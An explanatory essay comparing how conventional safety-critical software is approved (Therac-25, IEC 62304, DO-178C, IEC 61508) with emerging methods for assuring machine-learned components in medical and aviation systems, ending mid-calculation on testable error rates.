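# Caution before putting AI into critical systems such as healthcare, compared with the standards for conventional software

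## How conventional software is approved for critical systems

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Aircraft flight controls, chemical plant shutdown systems and hospital drug pumps are all critical systems that run on software. Most of this software is conventional, meaning that programmers wrote its behaviour as code to meet requirements stated beforehand. Artificial intelligence is now used in critical systems too, in medicine often to read scans and other patient data, but it learns its behaviour from examples. Many people urge caution about this use. Engineers and regulators already demand a good deal of conventional software, and how much of this caution is new depends on what they demand.

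Neither the regulator that lets a manufacturer sell a pump nor the hospital that buys it can know that the pump's software will never fail, so both must decide what they need to know before the software may affect a patient. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, calls a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, where risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The tolerable level depends on the setting (the same aircraft has one level in commercial service and another in military service). It cannot be calculated, so engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to debate what it should be. Engineers can supply a list of the ways the system could hurt someone, a safeguard for each, and evidence that the safeguards work.

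### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, killing some patients and seriously injuring others. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

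One programmer had written the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from routines for an older machine, and had left very little documentation. The preceding model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The analysts excluded software errors from the March 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, but when they pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

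When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible. It gave the same answer to a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. Three weeks later the Tyler machine overdosed a second patient. The software error behind the Tyler deaths was later found in the Therac-20 too, where the interlocks had kept it from hurting anybody and nobody had noticed it.

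Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing individual bugs is not enough to make complex software safe, because "there will always be another bug". AECL fixed flaws as they came to light, but the machine stayed dangerous. Leveson and Turner also pointed out that the case was unusual because it involved coding errors. In most computer-related accidents, they wrote, the code does exactly what its programmers intended, but the requirements omit something, such as an environmental condition nobody had thought of.

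The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later extended its procedures and guidelines to software. Aviation had a software guideline from the early 1980s, but medicine had no international process standard for software until 2006, when the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62304.

### One dose limit, from hazard to controlled change

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in. It stores a dose limit for each drug and will not start above that limit. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the amendment that gave IEC 62304 its present form, and ISO 14971, the companion standard for risk management.

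Work starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could cause harm, with their causes, severity and safeguards. With an opioid pump, the obvious harm is an overdose that stops the patient's breathing. The causes take longer to identify, and include a nurse typing 25 instead of 2.5, someone entering the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and a memory fault corrupting the stored maximum. The dose limit guards against the mistyped rate, but IEC also requires the manufacturer to check whether a safeguard could create a new hazardous situation. For example, a patient in severe pain may need more than the maximum, and the limit would stop the pump from delivering it.

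The safeguard then becomes a written requirement. "The pump shall prevent overdoses" would be useless, as nobody could test it. A usable version reads: the pump shall not start an infusion of this drug if the dose exceeds 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour. The software works the dose out from what the nurse entered:

dose = rate (mL/h) × concentration (mg/mL) ÷ weight (kg)

Suppose an infusion pump has a dose limit of 0.1 mg/kg/h, the drug concentration is 1 mg/mL, and the patient weighs 50 kg. The pump starts if the rate is set to 2.5 mL/h, which delivers 0.05 mg/kg/h. It does not start if the rate is set to 25 mL/h, because the dose would be 0.5 mg/kg/h, five times the limit.

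The design settles questions that the requirement left open, such as what the software should do when the nurse has entered no weight. For the most dangerous class of software, IEC requires a documented design detailed enough for a programmer to implement each unit correctly, even if the code itself is only ten lines long. The development plan must also include a procedure for identifying the kinds of defect that the chosen programming technology can introduce, such as numbers that overflow their storage, and for documenting evidence that these defects do not lead to unacceptable risk.

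Testers write their tests from the requirement. A dose of 0.099 must start, but a dose of 0.101, or one with the weight missing, must not. Each test lists the number of the requirement it checks. Before release, the manufacturer must confirm that it has tested or otherwise checked every requirement, that a record links requirements to tests, and that the results met the pass criteria. Each test record includes the expected result, the software version, the hardware set-up, the date and the person who ran the test.

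Engineers call this linkage traceability. An inspector can start from a hazard, such as an overdose caused by a mistyped rate, and trace it to the safeguard, the requirement, the design, the code and a dated test. She can also start from a line of code and find out why it is there. If no requirement accounts for the line, either a requirement is missing or the line should be removed.

At release, the manufacturer documents the known defects it has decided to leave in and archives the exact version. Any later change to the software must follow a set procedure. Suppose palliative-care wards complain that the limit blocks doses their patients need because they have built up a tolerance to opioids. The manufacturer writes a problem report, assesses how the problem affects safety, and raises a change request that someone must approve. Its records must link the report, the request and the approval.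 It then works out which development steps to repeat. Raising the limit for one drug from 0.1 to 0.2 changes one stored value, and the trace shows which tests depend on that value.

All the checks described so far are verification, which establishes whether a system meets its specification. Validation establishes whether the system serves its purpose in real use, and a pump can pass verification but fail validation. For example, the limit of 0.1 might be far too high for newborns, or nurses might tire of refusals and select a generic drug entry that has no limit. Tests written from the requirement will find neither problem, but a trial with nurses on a simulated ward might find both. IEC 62304 leaves validation to other standards, even for devices that consist entirely of software.

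In many industries the manufacturer gathers all of this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pump, the top claim might be that no single keying error can cause it to give an adult a fatal dose. Narrower claims about the limit, the display and the alarm support the top claim, each with its own tests or trials. The top claim is limited to adults because evidence from adult wards does not support use on newborns. The FDA has recommended since 2014 that makers of infusion pumps submit a safety case.

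### How rigour scales with harm

The work required depends on the harm the software could cause, so a program that prints appointment letters does not need all of these steps. The IEC sorts medical software into three classes by the worst harm it could contribute to, after taking into account safeguards outside the software. Class A software either cannot contribute to a hazardous situation or has outside safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In class B, an unacceptable risk remains, but the possible injury is not serious. In class C, the possible harm is death or serious injury. When classifying software, the manufacturer must assume a 100% probability that it will fail.

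According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, the documentation for class A chiefly covers requirements, system tests and release. Class B adds the architecture and the verification of the software's parts and their integration, and class C adds the detailed design. An opioid dose limit is class C, but the manufacturer can lower the class by adding a safeguard outside the software, such as a second processor with its own independent program that measures the flow and closes a clamp. A monitoring routine inside the same software system may reduce the risk, but it does not lower the class. AECL removed outside safeguards, which by this reasoning should have raised the demands on its software, but it did not change its approach to the software.

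The institute advises manufacturers to develop everything to class C anyway, and describes the standard as "the lower limit of non-professionalism". The institute is a consultancy, but Leveson and Turner had a similar worry about standards in general, that a company may come to feel it has met its moral responsibilities once it has complied.

The edition of IEC 62304 in force is 1.1, the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment, which IEC says will stay unchanged until 2028. One attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the turn of 2022. A new committee draft in 2025 drew nearly 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute expected no final draft before 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a vendor's review of the proposals, the draft would replace the three classes with two levels and confine its guidance on AI to an annex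 without new mandatory requirements. Manufacturers that build AI into devices today therefore work under a software standard with nothing specific to AI, and the next edition may not change that much.

Aviation grades its software more finely. Under DO-178C, a guideline that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, the software's level depends on how a failure would affect the aircraft. Each level has a set of objectives that the developer must show have been met, and for some of them, someone other than the author must check the work.

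| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With an independent checker | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the pump refuses to start if the dose is too high, the weight is missing, or the drug list has expired. Two tests satisfy decision coverage: one in which nothing is wrong and the pump starts, and one in which the dose is too high and it refuses. Neither test checks what happens when the weight is missing or the drug list has expired. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own.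 Here that takes four tests, one with nothing wrong and one for each fault alone, while trying every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, modified condition/decision coverage takes at least eleven tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, according to the National Academies committee, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Software guidelines are only part of the reason, along with pilot training, maintenance and redundant hardware, but the record shows that aircraft can rely on very complicated software with very few deaths.

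Factories and process plants use IEC 61508, a general standard from which car makers and others have derived their own. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, which a traffic light might need, to SIL 4, the strictest, and sets a range of failure rates for each. For a safety function that works continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million. Each higher level divides the rate by ten, so SIL 4 corresponds to between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the range is one failure in 10 to 100 demands at SIL 1 and one in 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4.

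Following a standard is not enough to give a manufacturer the right to sell. In the United States, a medical device reaches the market by one of three main routes, which also depend on risk. For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no such predecessor. If the FDA grants the request, later devices can claim equivalence to that device. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices, requires valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. Infusion pumps generally take the 510(k) route.

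### Why standards look at how software was made

The failure rates in IEC 61508 are better suited to hardware than to software. Hardware fails at random, as when motors wear out or sensors drift. An engineer can count the failures among thousands of identical sensors and work out a rate. The engineer can then calculate that if one sensor fails once in 10,000 uses, two independent sensors should fail together about once in 100 million.

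A software fault is systematic, meaning that it is present in every copy from the day of release and takes effect whenever the right circumstances arise. Two processors running the same faulty dose calculation will both pass the same wrong dose, so multiplying failure probabilities, which worked for sensors, gives a meaningless answer. AECL's analysts correctly recorded that software does not degrade through wear or fatigue, but they then counted only the computer errors caused by faulty components and stray radiation. Their estimates were therefore very small and left out software faults entirely.

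No practical amount of testing can demonstrate a software failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so standards judge software largely by how its makers developed it. For software in a safety function, IEC 61508 lists specification, design and testing techniques and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the integrity level. The reasoning is that people who write down the requirements, have someone review the design and trace every test will leave fewer faults than one programmer working alone without documents.

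It is sensible to infer from a careful development process that software is unlikely to fail, but nobody has a formula that turns compliance with class C, or 71 satisfied objectives, into a probability of failure. Leveson and Turner called good software-engineering practice a minimum and said that it will not prevent all errors. The evidence for conventional software is therefore indirect, and a fair comparison has to hold AI to that standard rather than to proof of safety. The process does, however, produce requirements in plain words and code that an outsider can check against them.

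### What a learned component is

Suppose the manufacturer decides that one fixed limit per drug is too crude and wants a limit based on the patient's age, weight, kidney function and earlier doses, but no programmer knows how to write that rule. So developers build a neural network, a large formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They collect records of past patients, each labelled with the highest dose that experts judged safe. To train the network, a program feeds in a record, compares the network's answer with the label, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers keep some records out of training as test data and use them to estimate how often the network errs on patients whose records were not used in training. The result is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour was set by training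 on data. Programmers wrote the training program and chose the formula's general shape, but they did not write the rule that sets each patient's limit.

Many networks are deterministic, meaning that they give the same output every time for the same input, although people often say that a lack of determinism is what distinguishes such a component from ordinary software. Developers can freeze the parameters after training, which makes the network a long but fixed calculation. If the hardware carries out the arithmetic in the same order, the same patient record produces the same limit today and next year. Some conventional software is less deterministic than this. The tasks inside the Therac-25's program shared memory without proper synchronisation, so the machine's behaviour could depend on timing, and Leveson and Turner found that this played an important part in the accidents.

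The two components differ in predictability, meaning whether engineers can foretell or bound a component's behavior on new inputs before it is used. An engineer who reads the one comparison that sets the fixed limit knows that the pump will refuse a dose of 0.7 or of 70, although no tester tried either. Testers of the network know its answers only for the patients in the test data. For a new patient who weighs a kilogram more and has slightly weaker kidneys, its answer will probably be close to its answers for similar patients. The National Academies committee calls this an assumption of smoothness, and says that safety depends on it and that it is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms. A reviewer cannot tell from the network's parameters whether the assumption holds for that patient. If the network sets the patient's limit ten times too high, repeating the test will produce the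 same error.

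## Requirements when behaviour is learned from data

An inspector can trace the infusion pump's refusal of 25 mL/h to one line of code, which compares the dose with the limit. In the network that sets a separate limit for each patient, she can't trace a requirement that patients with failing kidneys get a lower limit to any such line. The network's code turns the patient's record into a list of numbers. In each layer, it multiplies the numbers by parameters, adds up the results, and replaces negative sums with zero. None of these lines concerns kidneys. The limits the network sets for kidney patients depend on the values of thousands of parameters, which also affect the limits for everyone else.

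Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the same problem in the aircraft industry, where all three work. People cannot interpret a network's parameters, so developers cannot link them to requirements. Structural coverage also loses its value. Testers need several tests to cover the pump's code, but a network performs the same multiplications for every patient, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The step that replaces negative sums with zero has two possible outcomes, but the network repeats it thousands of times in one run, so both occur many times. With one patient record, a tester could probably meet the coverage target for aviation's level A while checking the network's answer for only that patient.

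Developers still write requirements for the product as a whole. Below that level, according to the National Academies committee, training examples replace the written specification. These examples are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect one for every possible input.

### Five properties of learned components

The National Academies committee lists five properties of machine learning that make it hard to fit into safety engineering: statistical error, unreliability outside the training data, difficulty recognising unfamiliar input, internal workings that are hard to interpret, and vulnerability to inputs crafted to cause errors. Conventional software has a version of each problem, but engineers usually have a better remedy for it.

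Training rarely eliminates errors on the training examples, and a network that makes none on them can still err on new inputs. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image recognition, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent. The committee contrasts this with the failure rates below one in a billion that IEC 61508 envisages for critical subsystems, and says that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is a little unfair, since one figure counts errors per photograph and the other is the strictest rate for a function that works continuously. For a function that acts only on demand, a 5% failure rate would be good enough for SIL 1 but at least 500 times too high for SIL 4. Conventional software also makes errors when it interprets noisy signals. A heart monitor with hand-written rules, for example, misses some abnormal rhythms and raises false alarms.

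Conventional software is also unreliable in conditions its makers did not foresee, and Leveson and Turner blamed most computer-related accidents on such omissions. But programmers can write down the limits they have thought of. For example, a pump designed for body weights between 2 and 250 kg can reject an entry of 900 kg. Nobody can state such a range for an X-ray with millions of pixels, because every image differs from every other in most of its pixels. Many projects also train on data collected for another purpose, so nobody decided what the data should cover. Developers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it also learns from data and makes mistakes.

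Conventional software can be opaque, though less so than a neural network. Its code can be poorly documented, as the Therac-25's was, and no single person understands a program of several million lines. But given enough time, an engineer can work out what each line is for. Engineers can see that a neural network picks out features of an image, but they can hardly tell how it defines them, so they cannot inspect the network for gaps.

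Attackers can also craft inputs that cause errors. In the committee's example, a change too small for a person to see made a network label a school bus as an ostrich. Conventional software also has security holes, but a programmer who finds one can usually repair it. Defences for networks are weaker. The committee found in 2025 that the best systems on RobustBench, a public ranking of these defences, got little more than 70% of images right under attack. To attack a network that reads X-rays, someone would first need access to the hospital's images, so the other four properties probably matter more for that use.

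### Shortcuts and underspecified models

Training strengthens any pattern that reduces the error, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Researchers call reliance on irrelevant patterns shortcut learning. The National Academies committee mentions a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs and used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. A network could identify which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, apparently helped by the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Ranking patients by institution alone, without looking at their lungs, predicted pneumonia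 with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both institutions scored 0.93 on new images from the same two places and 0.82 on images from a third.

Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported a more dangerous case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). In a large public collection of chest X-rays, most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A neural network for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. The overall score of 0.87 hid this difference, and the patients without a drain were the ones who still needed a diagnosis.

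*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, called underspecification. Training starts from random parameters, and many different final settings can do equally well on the test data. D'Amour's team trained the same network for detecting diabetic eye disease several times, changing only the random start. The resulting networks had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two programs written from the same specification will also differ wherever it leaves behaviour undefined, but a reviewer can find the differences by reading the code. With two networks, she has to guess which inputs will reveal them.

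Medical models have become much larger since these networks were built. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that models that matched experts on average at reading chest X-rays missed disease in Black patients and women more often than radiologists did. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft found that leading general models, including GPT-5, often answered medical image questions correctly even with the image removed. Developers have since replaced those models, so the exact rates are out of date, but larger models were still using shortcuts in late 2025.

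### From a clinical wish to requirements

If the training data act as the specification, developers need requirements for the data. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which covers the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) outline its six stages in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and adapt them to training by trial and error. At each stage, developers produce documents and part of the safety argument. If something fails at a late stage, they return to an earlier one.

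Suppose a hospital asks for software that can "detect a collapsed lung on X-ray". A lung collapses when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. Small collapses often heal without treatment, but a large one can kill. The software should flag suspicious X-rays so that a radiologist reads them first. The numbers below are invented.

In the first stage, safety scoping, the team describes the system and its operational domain, the stated conditions under which the software may be used, and decides which safety requirements the learned component has to meet. The operational domain might be adults in the emergency department, frontal chest X-rays, four listed types of X-ray machine, and no patients who have had a lung removed. The main hazard is that the network misses a large collapse and the X-ray waits in the queue with the normal ones. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements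 from this stage are correct, so the evidence for them must come from elsewhere in the safety case.

Conventional software can enforce most of this operational domain. It can read the patient's age, the view and the machine type from the image file and reject any image outside the permitted values, and testers can check this the same way they check the dose limit. However, the file may not record that a surgeon has removed a lung. A second network could look for that, but the National Academies committee warns that errors in such a detector can also threaten safety.

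In the second stage, the team rewrites the safety requirements in a form machine-learning engineers can use. A first version might require the component to flag at least 95% of collapses wider than 2 cm and no more than 10% of X-rays without a collapse. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapse wider than 2 cm and the rest show none, a component that just meets this requirement flags 19 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980, so about one flag in six is correct.

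A network that relies on the drain shortcut could still meet this version of the requirement. Suppose the test data contain 200 large collapses, 160 of them with a chest drain. A network that flags 159 of the 160 with a drain and 31 of the 40 without one finds 190 of the 200, or 95%, but misses more than a fifth of the untreated patients. The team should therefore require 95% separately for patients without a drain, for X-rays taken at the bedside, for each type of machine, and for any other group in which it can imagine the network doing worse.

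Probabilistic requirements are easy to misstate. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a robot vehicle that "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". Presumably they mean at most one collision in ten missions, but the literal meaning is that only one mission in ten will be free of collisions.

The third stage is data management. AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties:

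| Property | Question | Possible requirement for the X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the operational domain? | All images come from the four listed machine types and show adults |
| Accuracy | Are the labels right? | Three radiologists label each image, and a CT scan settles disagreements |
| Balance | Are the proportions suitable? | At least half of the collapses have no chest drain |
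| Completeness | Do the data cover the whole domain? | Each machine type contributes standing and bedside images, with and without a collapse |

The team must also write a report that justifies these requirements. The team could add to the table a requirement that no patient appear in both the training data and the test data, since a network might otherwise score well by recognising patients.

Developers train the model in the fourth stage, model learning, where they also log their choices and run their own tests. The National Academies committee suggests plotting accuracy against the number of training examples. If the curve is still rising, more data should help. If it has flattened below 95%, the developers need better images, better labels or a different design.

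A separate team carries out verification, the fifth stage. The committee recommends that this team write its own data requirements and collect its own data, so that the test does not repeat the developers' oversights. To look for shortcuts, testers can alter parts of the image that should not matter, for example by erasing the metal markers and drains, and see whether the network's answers change. They could also ask for several copies of the network trained from different random starts and compare them group by group to look for underspecification. If the chosen network does badly on patients without a drain, the project returns to the third stage to collect more images of such patients.

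In the last stage, model deployment, the team connects the network to the hospital's systems, tests it in realistic scenarios and logs erroneous behaviour. One scenario might be an image that arrives upside down.

After all this, an inspector can again follow a record from the delayed diagnosis to the 95% figure for patients without a drain, the requirement for images of such patients, the data set, the training run and the test result. But she cannot start from a parameter and work back. Reliance on chest drains, like a stray line of code, is behaviour that no requirement accounts for. No reviewer could have found it by going through the parameters, so somebody had to suspect drains and test for them.

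The completed file shows how often the network errs on data that match the stated domain, and that it passed tests for the shortcuts its developers thought of, but it does not rule out shortcuts they missed. The National Academies committee says that validity rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, in particular that the data vary in every way that will matter in use.

### Where the 95% comes from

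A numerical requirement should follow from the harm it is meant to prevent. Aviation has tables of tolerable failure rates for this purpose, but engineers have so far broken these rates down only for hardware. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, says that current guidance does not explain how to derive performance requirements for a learned component from a tolerable failure rate, and proposes an initial method.

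The example system warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a no-entry sign, which a network detects in video from an onboard camera. An earlier safety assessment rated loss of the warning as minor and tolerable once in 1,000 flight hours. It allowed the learned component to cause a missed sign on 4 flights in 10,000. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, assuming that an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. The network has 12 images in which to detect a sign, and the component reports the sign once enough of them contain a detection.

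Under this scheme the network can be quite inaccurate on single images. Suppose, with numbers that are not Pai's, that six detections out of 12 are enough, and that the network misses the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses are independent, the component overlooks the sign only when the network misses it in seven or more images:

P(sign overlooked) = Σ (k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(12 − k) ≈ 0.00005

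Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result is 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit in the safety assessment.

However, successive video images show almost the same scene, and a frozen network gives the same answer to the same input. If snow covers half the sign, the network may well miss it in all 12 images. In the worst case, 12 images give the network no better chance of detecting the sign than one would, so the component overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. The requirements must therefore limit both the miss rate per image and how often misses occur together.

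Makers of medical devices have less guidance, because ISO 14971 requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not supply the numbers. The 95% figure for the X-ray reader would rest on the manufacturer's judgement, perhaps informed by how many collapsed lungs radiologists miss and how long an unflagged X-ray waits to be read.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone further than most in writing down a process for checking behaviour learned from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out its version, called learning assurance, in a concept paper in March 2024. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component performs as required, handles inputs that were not in its training data, and is robust.

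Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues list include complete and correctly labelled data, tests on independent data that reflect real operating conditions, and records of how each version of the model was produced. Developers train the model on powerful computers, but the aircraft carries a smaller one, so they must also show that converting the model to run on the smaller one has not made it worse.

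Applicants should also give a numerical bound on how well the model will perform on new inputs, an objective that is much harder to meet. Such mathematical bounds exist, but the National Academies committee says that they depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice. EASA admits that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. For now, it will not accept learned components at levels A or B, and it allows components trained without labelled examples only at level D.

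The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a different concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, which is that the industry's similar draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as the model's precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour inside and outside the operational domain, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

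The FAA's argument has merit, because a reviewer of conventional software can read the code as well as the development records, and a neural network has no equivalent of readable code. Yet measurements of the finished model can also mislead, as the standard test did for D'Amour's eye-disease networks. Records of where the data came from might have revealed that a type of camera was missing from it. A sound safety case therefore needs both measurements of the model and records of its data.

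The FAA has agreed on a way to certify one learned component. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted a method for showing that this evidence meets the rules. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Developers can in principle use the older algorithm to check the network's answer for any input. Such a check is rarely available, and no conventional algorithm exists for collapsed lungs.

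Neither the European rules nor the industry standard was final in early October 2026. EASA published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA drew up in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the specifications to individual fields of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the first as a proposal and did not mention the second. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a new draft of the concept paper, which extends the paper to cover training by trial and error and systems that operate with no person present.

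EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States have been writing the industry standard, called ED-324 or ARP6983, through a joint committee that dates from 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target of June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked examples to follow in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only components that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Until the standard and the rules are final, EASA handles applications project by project, guided by the concept paper.

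## How low an error rate testing can show

Suppose a tester runs the X-ray reader on 100 patients with a large collapsed lung, and it flags all of them. She can't conclude that it never misses one. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would still flag all 100 more than a third of the time. If the rate were 10%, that would happen about once in 38,000 such tests. The test therefore rules out high miss rates but not low ones.

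### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a component fails on one trial, and assume the trials are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

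When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 100 patients therefore support a claim that the X-ray reader misses fewer than 3% of large collapses. For a system that runs continuously, T hours without a failure give a bound of 3/T per hour.

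The rule assumes that trials are independent, and ten X-rays of the same patient are not ten independent trials. In the taxiing example, Pai calculates that testers need 26,393 independent images to be 99.9% sure that the network's measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. A few minutes of video from one taxiway might contain that many images, but they would not be independent, because they would show only a handful of different signs. The trials must also resemble real use, and testers cannot check that with a formula.

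### One failure in a billion hours

The strictest requirements for critical systems allow about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish such reliability for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.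 They also explain why a target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable. Even at that rate, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

One way engineers have tried to avoid the waiting time is to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once 23 bugs were removed. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

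Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and have the versions vote on each output. The versions' failures are not independent. If they were, and three versions each failed on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. To find out how often the versions fail together, testers would have to run them for as long as they would have run a single program.

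Systems that receive few inputs are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check the same aviation target in about 16 months. However, they must also know the right answer to each input. A second program can work out the infusion pump's dose and check millions of answers overnight, but radiologists must judge whether each image given to the X-ray reader shows a collapse, and they are sometimes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that more of the remaining doubt now concerned whether the test could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

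These arguments were all about conventional software, not AI, and regulators had to approve that software anyway. The committee that wrote the 1985 edition of aviation's software guideline found no method of estimating software failure rates that it could trust, so it gave guidance on good development practice instead of setting a numerical requirement. Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation was demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". In 2011 they complained that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what compliance with an integrity level implies about a system's reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 even while stating that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

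British guidance for nuclear plants, as Littlewood and Strigini described it in 1993, was more cautious. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully it was made, and they had to add separate safeguards if the plant needed greater reliability. Littlewood and Strigini held that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do, so they rejected others' later use of figures like this as a general limit.

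### Comparing 5% with one in a billion

The National Academies committee contrasts 5% with one in a billion, but the first is a rate per image and the second is a rate per hour. Comparing them requires knowing how many images the system handles each hour.

A camera that takes ten images a second delivers 36,000 an hour, and a network that gets 5% of them wrong makes 1,800 errors an hour. If each error were dangerous, meeting the target would require an error rate per image of

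10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴

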